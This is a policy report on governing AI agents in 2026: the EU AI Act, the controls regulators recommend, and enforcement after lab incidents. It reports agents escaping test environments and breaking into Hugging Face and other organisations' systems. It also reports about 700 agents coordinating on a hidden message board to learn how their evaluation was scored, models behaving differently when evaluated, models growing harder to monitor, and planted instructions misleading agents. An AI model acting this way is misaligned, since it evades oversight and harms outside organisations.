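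They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. It lost money over the month. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. This system did substantially better in Anthropic's office, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

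The experiments took place in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the losses are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The difference between the two offices is more relevant to the law. The same system did well in one office and badly in the other, where people treated it differently. A provider that tests an agent with cooperative testers before sale may learn little about how it will behave with customers who try to exploit it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) are poorly suited to agents, although robustness fits best.

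An agent's behaviour depends partly on software that its provider did not make. Schnurr's hospital example shows how this can matter even when each system has passed its own assessment. The hospital uses four systems, each from a different vendor. The first estimates how risky an operation would be for a patient. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses the same estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds.

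The vendor of the risk estimator then releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned for such updates in its assessment, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors tested their products with the old scores. If a patient who would have scored 70 now scores 55, the ward system may wait longer before it calls a nurse, even though nobody has changed that system. Patients may face a new risk without any vendor having to repeat its assessment.

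The Commission's single-system rule does not clearly solve this, because it appears in the part of the draft on Annex III uses, and the hospital's four systems are medical products. Even if they counted as one system, somebody would have to test them together, and no single vendor has access to all of them.

**Roles.** Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing gaps in what each company in the supply chain knows. They call the resulting division of responsibility a "many hands" problem and doubt that requiring providers to disclose more will fix it. The office assistant case supports their argument, since a few sentences in a sales brochure may determine which company is the provider.

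The Act's categories fit the recruitment agent about as well as they fit older recruitment software, because the agent has a stated purpose, a known provider and an identifiable customer. The criticism is therefore stronger for general agents that can do almost anything than for agents that a company sells for one job.

Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the existing rules. They argue that an agent's duties depend on the field it works in, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects. Its internal design matters much less, since most agents are language models that call tools. They apply this to nine kinds of agent. An agent that answers customers' questions mainly has transparency and data protection duties, but it becomes high-risk if it contributes to credit decisions. A coding agent may come under the EU's product cybersecurity law if its code ends up in a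 product.

They advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. For the recruitment agent, the list might include reading applicant records, ranking candidates, writing to them and changing managers' calendars. The software firm can then see that ranking candidates makes the agent high-risk and that writing to them means the transparency rules apply.

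This is good advice for an agent with a fixed set of tools. It is harder to follow for an agent that can browse the web, write its own programs and connect to new services, because its provider cannot list every action in advance. An agent's actions can also differ from what its provider intended. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose can make it high-risk before anyone has used it. The list should therefore cover what customers could reasonably expect the agent to do as well as what it has done in tests.

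The two papers disagree mainly about whether careful use of the Act's existing categories is enough, which depends a good deal on how much agents change after sale.

### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour that nobody intended. An agent can drift because it stores memories of earlier tasks, adjusts to feedback, or relies on outside tools that change. The Act allows for some of this. Its definition of an AI system includes adaptation after deployment, and changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications. It is difficult to decide when an agent has adapted beyond what its provider expected.

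Suppose the software firm tests its recruitment agent before sale on equally qualified applicants, and the agent recommends 30% of both the over-50s and the under-50s for interview, a ratio of 1. The firm expects the agent's memory to cause some variation, so in its assessment it allows the ratio to move between 0.9 and 1.1. After six months at the hotel chain, the agent still recommends 30% of the younger group but only 18% of the older one, so the ratio has fallen to 0.6.

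The change happened after sale, went beyond what the firm had planned for, and affects compliance, so it seems to meet the definition of a substantial modification. But it is unclear who made the change. The firm designed the memory, while the hotel's managers supplied the feedback that changed the agent's behaviour. Treating the hotel chain as the new provider would be harsh, since its managers only used the product as the firm intended. The better answer is probably that the firm remains responsible, because it chose to let the agent learn from feedback and has to monitor the product after sale.

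The firm then has to find the cause. If it kept a record of what the agent stored and when, it might discover that the agent had stored repeated rejections of older applicants for night shifts by managers at three hotels. It could delete those memories, run the test again and check that the ratio had recovered. But if the memory, the model and several outside tools had all changed over the same six months and the firm had kept no usable record, it could not tell which change caused the problem, show when the agent stopped complying, or be confident that a repair would last.

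Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". This rules out selling a high-risk agent that learns continuously and keeps no adequate record of doing so, but not one that adapts in ways the provider can trace. A provider can avoid the problem by limiting what the agent remembers, although this may make the agent less useful.

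Gardhouse and colleagues add that regulators have no good way to notice drift themselves, because the Act relies on intermittent oversight. An authority that inspected the recruitment agent in January would have found a ratio of 1 and might not return for years. The firm's own monitoring therefore matters more for an agent than for a product that stays the same. Regulators in several countries have begun to specify the controls they expect.

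### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers more time to deal with these problems. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law postponed the duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

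The European Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Another delay is a real possibility, since the European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still under development.

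The delay matters for agents because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A software firm could release its recruitment agent before that date and argue that later changes in its behaviour are drift, not changes in design. An authority might well reject this argument if the firm had also replaced the model or added tools, but a gradual change in the agent's memory would be harder to classify. Public authorities benefit less from the exemption, because providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for their use must comply by August 2030 even if the systems are otherwise exempt.

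The amendments also gave the AI Office its exclusive authority over systems made by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. As exceptions, national authorities oversee some of these systems, such as AI in regulated products and certain systems used in law enforcement, border control, the courts and finance.

This arrangement makes sense because when one company makes both parts, a fault may lie in either, and a single supervisor can examine them together. It also prevents 27 national authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same widely used assistant. However, the division depends on who owns the companies, not on how dangerous the agent is, so two almost identical recruitment agents could have different supervisors.

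The Commission is also writing procedural rules for these cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the AI Office would normally have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation could see the case file only through outside advisers. The long period may be useful for agents, since drift can take months to appear and longer to trace.

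The new division of supervision makes it more important who the provider is. Suppose the model's developer also made the hotel chain's office assistant. If the developer marketed the assistant for every task, the developer is the provider of a high-risk system, and the AI Office supervises that system. If the developer clearly excluded recruitment and the hotel chain used the assistant to sort applicants anyway, the hotel chain becomes the provider. Because the hotel chain has no corporate link to the developer, a national authority would presumably take the case, while the AI Office would remain responsible for the model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division of authority and could delay action. In this example, the two authorities might have to examine the developer's marketing to determine which of them should supervise the system.

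## 2026: Controls that regulators ask for on agents

While the EU was working out who is responsible for an agent, authorities in several countries published advice on how to control one, very little of it binding. The texts differ in detail but together cover six safeguards: limits on tools and data, human approval for actions that are hard to undo, an identity for each agent, logs that can be traced back to a person, tests of whole workflows, and a way to stop the agent.

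### The texts and their legal force

The most detailed text is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the first version appeared in January as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The current version draws on comments from more than 60 companies and includes case studies from many of them.

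The most cautious guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project on how companies can identify their agents and control their access, and much of the paper consists of questions to industry. NIST has also proposed "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, including single agents and groups of agents.

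Three European draft standards would add technical detail to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The drafts are confidential, so Nannini and colleagues describe their public scope. The standard on risk management (prEN 18228) requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account. prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity, including where in a system to enforce limits on an agent's access. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by the Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents.

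| Text | Latest version | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026 | No |
| Joint guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partners | 1 May 2026 | No |
| NIST paper by Booth and colleagues | Draft, February 2026; comments closed on 2 April | No |
| European draft standards on risk, oversight, logging and cybersecurity | Still under development in October 2026 | No; once the EU cites them, following them gives a presumption of conformity |
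| AI Act requirements that those standards would support | Amended July 2026 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agents, and that its British and Spanish counterparts have also commented on them. Data protection law already binds any company whose agent handles personal data.

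### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose the hotel chain also uses an agent to pay the 400 supplier invoices it receives by email each week. For each invoice, the agent takes eight steps, such as extracting the amount, finding the matching purchase order, checking the supplier's details and sending the payment. That makes 3,200 steps a week.

Under the classification by Nannini and colleagues, data protection duties apply to such an agent, but it is not high-risk unless it helps to assess someone's creditworthiness. The AI Act's requirements on logging and human oversight will therefore not cover it, even after they start to apply. The hotel chain has to decide for itself how much of the official advice to follow.

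The authorities also disagree on whether a company should use an agent for payments at all. Payments are hard to call low-risk, so the six cyber agencies would presumably advise against it. IMDA accepts such uses if the controls are strong enough, and one of its case studies is a company that runs its monthly payroll with an agent.

### Limits on tools and data

A written instruction is a weak limit on an agent because language models do not reliably separate their operator's instructions from other text they read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem and cites a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which instructions planted in outside content misled a GPT-4 agent about one time in four. Newer models may do better, but a company would need a far lower failure rate before it trusted an instruction alone to protect its bank account.

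IMDA therefore recommends enforcing limits in the software around the model. If an agent should not use a tool, the company should remove the tool or make it read-only, so the limit holds whatever the model outputs. IMDA still considers checks by another model useful where a fixed rule is hard to write, such as for detecting harmful content.

The invoice agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders and pay known suppliers, but it doesn't need to edit the supplier register. The hotel chain can give it a payment tool that accepts only a supplier number and looks up the bank account itself. An invoice with a false account number then can't redirect the money, however convincing it is.

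ASD's ACSC and its partners add that software should check an agent's permissions at every request. If it checks them only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using access it should have lost. They also advise companies to prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a new digital credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The hardware also stores salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference numbers, so it has no sensitive data to leak.

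### Human approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. It lists payments as irreversible, but elsewhere describes a setup where the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The hotel chain could set that amount at €5,000 and also require approval for the first payment to any supplier.

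According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs human approval. Requests to delete logs should always require a person's approval.

IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk clearly, instead of giving the reviewer pages of raw data. For the riskiest actions, the reviewer can be asked to write down a reason before approving or rejecting. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

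Dayos, a software company, used similar reasoning to sort the requests that reach its IT support agent. It scored each type by how much damage a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | Resolve it alone; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
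| 30% | Failed connection between two systems | Diagnose it and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Change to security settings | Nothing |

### An identity for each agent

If several agents share one password, or an agent uses its owner's login, nobody can tell afterwards which agent or person acted. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. A central register should link each identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and record whether the agent acts independently or on behalf of a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

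The cyber agencies want companies to regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent not on it. They also prefer credentials that expire when a job is complete. In one of their scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent gains the same access and can approve payments. The records look normal because every action is logged under the trusted agent's name. Identifying an agent is therefore of limited use unless its permissions are also narrow.

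Booth and colleagues want to build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets software act for a user with limited permissions and without the user's password. But much is still unsettled. They ask how to give an agent the minimum access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources and the result is more sensitive than any one of them. The project would initially cover only agents inside companies, leaving out unknown agents from outside.

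### Logs that lead back to a person

Booth and colleagues propose linking each action to the agent that took it, and each agent to the user who delegated the task. For a payment to a laundry company, the hotel chain's log might include the invoice, the purchase order, the agent's identity and version, each tool call, the payment limit in force and the manager who approved the exception. An investigator could use these entries to tell whether the agent misread the invoice or the manager approved the wrong amount.

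ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend running agents without write access to logs, and IMDA advises companies to make sure that nobody can delete records of failures.

The cyber agencies warn that agents produce large, repetitive logs in which important events are hard to find, and that the record of one task may be scattered across several agents. IMDA suggests prioritizing high-risk activities, such as payments and database changes. It also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Tool calls are better evidence because they record what the agent sent to other systems.

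### Testing the whole workflow

An agent can produce a correct final report after taking an unauthorised step. IMDA recommends testing whether the agent completes the task, follows company policy, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools in the right order with the right inputs. Because an agent may behave differently each time, testers should run the same task several times and also try slight variations. If agents will work together, testers should also test them together.

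Two case studies illustrate such tests. In the first, the Singapore government and Google tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. One agent filled in applications for social assistance and, in a significant number of cases, included unnecessary personal details. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. In the second, an AI consultancy tested whether a property company's agent respected the access rights of its staff. The testers logged in as seven users with different rights and held long conversations that gradually approached forbidden topics, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue.

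The hotel chain would need a copy of its payment system that moves no money. It could then send the agent duplicate invoices, unreadable scans and mismatched purchase orders, and interrupt the connection halfway through a payment. These tests would also supply some information that the EU's Model Documentation Form leaves out, such as how often the agent finishes a task without a mistake.

IMDA recommends reviewing an agent again after its model or tools change, and launching it gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. The cyber agencies add that some models behave differently during evaluation, which is another reason to keep monitoring an agent in real use.

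### A way to stop the agent

IMDA recommends matching the response to the type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one should pause the agent until a person has looked at the alert, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting the agent down and switching to another process. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want agents to stop and ask for help when uncertain, and companies to be able to restore an earlier working version.

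Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. If a manager halts the invoice agent on Thursday afternoon, it may already have sent 250 of the week's 400 payments. Someone then has to work out which payments went out, ask the bank to recall any that were wrong, and pay the remaining suppliers by hand. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do such work once agents have taken it over, so companies should keep training them to do it.

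### Which safeguard stops which failure

| Failure | Main safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice gives a false bank account | Limits on tools | The payment goes to the account in the supplier register |
| The agent reads €1,480.00 as €148,000 | Human approval | The amount exceeds €5,000, so a manager checks it |
| An outsider finds a credential from last month's payment run | Agent identity | The credential has expired |
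| The bank connection fails and the agent pays the same invoice twice | Workflow testing | The fault appears in the test system before launch |
| The agent starts paying invoices from last year's archive | A way to stop the agent | An alert about unusual activity pauses it |
| A supplier disputes a payment after three months | Logs | Staff can trace the invoice, the agent and the approver |

Several failures have a second safeguard. For example, a payment tool that rejects invoice numbers it has already processed would also prevent the double payment. Logs do not prevent failures by themselves, but without them the hotel chain might fix the wrong part of the system.

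### Human approval over hundreds of steps

Approval is the weakest of the six safeguards because it depends on a person's attention. A manager who spent 20 seconds approving each of the invoice agent's 3,200 weekly steps would need almost 18 hours a week. Approving only the 400 payments would take a little over two hours, but 20 seconds is too short to compare an invoice with a purchase order. If the limits select 30 payments a week for review, the manager can spend five minutes on each in about the same time.

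There is little direct evidence on how well people oversee agents. Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue and automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) as the characteristic problems of agents that rely on human approval, but their paper is a literature review and did not test the people who give approval. IMDA expects automation bias to get worse as agents improve, because people tend to trust a system that has been reliable.

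Two cases that IMDA describes are consistent with this. Tencent's coding agent can read files without permission but needs permission once per session to edit them. It can get lasting permission for a routine command, but it asks again if a later command looks suspicious, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. GovTech found that constant requests burdened its staff, so it let them run agents in a closed environment where some commands need no approval. IMDA does not report how many mistakes the reviewers caught in either case, so these cases do not show how much safety frequent approval adds.

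To detect careless reviewing, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections may mean that reviewers approve everything, but rejections will also be rare if the agent makes few mistakes. If one in 200 requests is wrong, a manager who reviews 30 a week will see an error about once every seven weeks. It would take many months to distinguish a perfect reviewer, who would reject 0.5% of requests, from a careless one who rejects none. The hotel chain would learn more by adding a few deliberately wrong invoices each month and counting how many the manager catches.

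Human approval is therefore best kept for a small number of important decisions, with other safeguards covering the rest. In the example, 370 payments of up to €5,000 each go out without review every week, which could in theory total €1.85 million. A weekly cap of €300,000, enforced by the payment system, would limit the loss without human review.

### What developers publish about their agents

A company that buys an agent needs to know which of these safeguards the agent has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers make public about 30 widely used general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. The information dates from the end of 2025.

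Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card (a document on capabilities and safety), separate from any for the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and no information on third-party testing was found for 23. Across eight safety-related topics for each agent, 135 of 240 entries were blank. Business platforms had the highest share of blank entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications.

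The index also recorded features that correspond to most of the safeguards regulators ask for:

| Feature | Agents with public documentation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Isolation from other systems | 9 |
| Stable identifiers that websites can verify | 7 |
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Third-party safety testing | 3 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

Four agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms only let customers stop all agents at once. Three developer tools required confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as payments.

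These counts measure disclosure, so an agent may have a safeguard that its developer has not described. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but companies commented substantively on only four of the 30. Developers may also have published more during 2026. Still, the developers of nine agents published scores on capability tests, so they were evidently able to test their agents and publish the results when they chose to.

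The problem is greatest for a customer that builds its own agent on a business platform, because the platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. HubSpot, for example, said that an outside firm had tested the security of its agents, but published neither the method nor the results. IMDA advises such customers to settle security and data protection in the contract, and to ask for a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If the supplier can't provide them, the customer should look for another product or restrict what the agent can do, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data.

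## August to December 2026: First enforcement and the question of models in testing

Most official advice on controlling agents is for companies that have chosen to deploy them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, and Google disclosed a similar incident in September. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, within days of the first disclosures. The Commission's first cases may therefore depend on whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

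### What the Commission can do

The duties of model providers had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a set of powers that increase in severity:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | When it needs to check compliance | Technical documentation, model reports, training summaries and other records |
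| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk | Access to the model, including its source code; independent experts can run the tests |
| Require measures (Article 93) | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk | An order to comply or to add safeguards |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | In the most extreme cases | Limited or no availability in the EU |
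| Fine the provider (Article 101) | When the provider breaks the rules or obstructs the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose the AI Office doubts the developer's finding that the model in the example could complete only 22 of its 50 network break-in tasks. The Office would first ask for the test records. If these were incomplete, its experts could run the tasks themselves. If the model then completed 45, the developer's threshold for its critical tier, the Commission could require stronger safeguards. If the developer could not provide them, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model from the EU.

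The fixed sum matters mainly to small companies. A provider with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million, even though 3% of its turnover is €3 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion.

A company can also be fined for obstructing the AI Office, even if its model complies. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that this covers refusing a request, giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer a first request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission can also interview a company's staff.

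Many cases may end without a fine. Before requiring measures, the Act lets the AI Office open a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law. This avoids a long dispute, but it can leave the meaning of the law unsettled because no court has to rule on it.

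### The staff available

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in a reply to a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that would use the new powers.

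On 31 July, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Two months later, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The new staff may not have started by then, or may have joined other units. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, fewer than the 100 that the chairs of the Code of Practice recommended in 2025. Christoph cites a report in which the policy organisation Pour Demain calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

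The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The panel's members are mostly academics who serve part-time, so they can help with a difficult evaluation but can't replace permanent staff.

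### The incidents of 2026

Four incidents have shaped the debate in Brussels:

| Company | Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In May, models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages | OpenAI did not report it to the EU; the Commission later confirmed this |
| OpenAI | In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
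| Anthropic | During tests, models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations | Anthropic found the cases in a review and disclosed them at the end of July |
| Google | During a security test, a Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September |

In October, Virkkunen cited more than 20 documented cases from 2026 in which leading developers lost control of a model, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

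OpenAI later disclosed that more than 700 agents had escaped its internal controls in the July incident and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. On 1 October it said it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents might have accessed.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers, so hiding the answers more securely would not have removed their main reason for the attack.

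Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents. According to Faisal, the company halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and informed the affected organisations four days later. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said its model had believed the systems it entered were part of the test.

The RubyGems incident is the most awkward for EU supervision. OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which requires serious incidents to be reported within days. Yet Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a report that the AI Act required. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did inform EU officials of their later incidents.

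### The requests for information

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers began, Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complex than that suggests.

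There were two sets of questions. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked:

- how they protect their models and the hardware, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that this set did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. She did not name the recipients.

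The second set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The Commission chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about the incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. Also on 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the European Commission's security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission had called the panel's special meeting to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that helps to build its successors.

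In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Britain's AI Security Institute published such a finding in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

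These later questions go further than the August ones. A company could answer the August questions largely by describing its policies, but to say how many incidents occurred, it has to search its records and give a specific number. If the number proved wrong, the Commission could fine the company for a misleading answer without settling any dispute about testing.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

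This pace is similar to that of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect, but that none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. The EU also faces political pressure to go slowly. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under another law in July.

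### California and the federal government

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

An allegation of this kind avoids much of the argument in Brussels, because whether OpenAI had begun to sell the model matters less if a court accepts that the harm was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to address the risks of internal use, which the AI Act does not explicitly require.

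A legal nonprofit had already sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

| Action | Position in early December 2026 |
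|---|---|
| Commission's copyright questions to more than 30 companies | No published findings |
| Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Replies received; assessment under way |
| Formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Not yet open; possible in December or January |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending |
| FTC investigation | Demands for documents sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |

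### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the two cases raise the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers and the Commission disagree on this, and the Commission has given more than one answer.

**The case for an exemption.** Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny reports that he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape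 from a test as putting an agent into service.

The structure of the law supports him. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment a company offers something to others. An exemption for work before that point is also sensible, because it lets a university or start-up experiment with a model it may never release without first setting up a compliance department.

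**The case for duties from the start of training.** The Commission told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's "entire lifecycle", which begins with the main pre-training run and ends when the provider retires the model. Its 2025 guidelines define the lifecycle the same way, but they do not bind courts.

The statute gives the Commission some support for applying the Act to models before release. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. If the Act applied only after release, the word "development" would cover only further work on a model already on the market. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can also arise months before release, and it would have little purpose if unreleased models were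 completely exempt.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, said "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but considers the AI Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This position is easier to defend politically, because it leaves ordinary research alone, but it has less support in the text. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, which do not include accidental escapes.

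### The Hugging Face case under each reading

The three readings give different answers about what OpenAI had to do:

| Question | Exempt until release | Duties from pre-training | Duties once the EU market is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have to assess the risk of an escape before the test? | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Did it have to keep the test secure? | No | Yes | Probably not |
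| Did it have to report the breach, if serious enough? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the Commission require changes to later tests? | No | Yes | Unclear |

Under Scannell's reading, the Act covers no part of the breach. Hugging Face could still sue, and prosecutors could use computer crime law. Gori pointed out to Soares that product liability law could be less help, because a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A court would then have to decide whether the company's not wanting the escape is enough, or whether to examine what the company did to prevent one.

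On the anonymous official's reading, the effect on the market is fairly easy to show, because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The difficulty is instead that, if no duty applied during the test, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape. The Commission could complain about what happened afterwards, such as late reporting, but hardly about poor preparation.

Yet the Commission seems to have poor preparation in mind. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That charge requires the broader reading, under which the duties begin with pre-training. The Commission will probably have to defend that reading in court, even though saying that it leaves testing alone would be easier.

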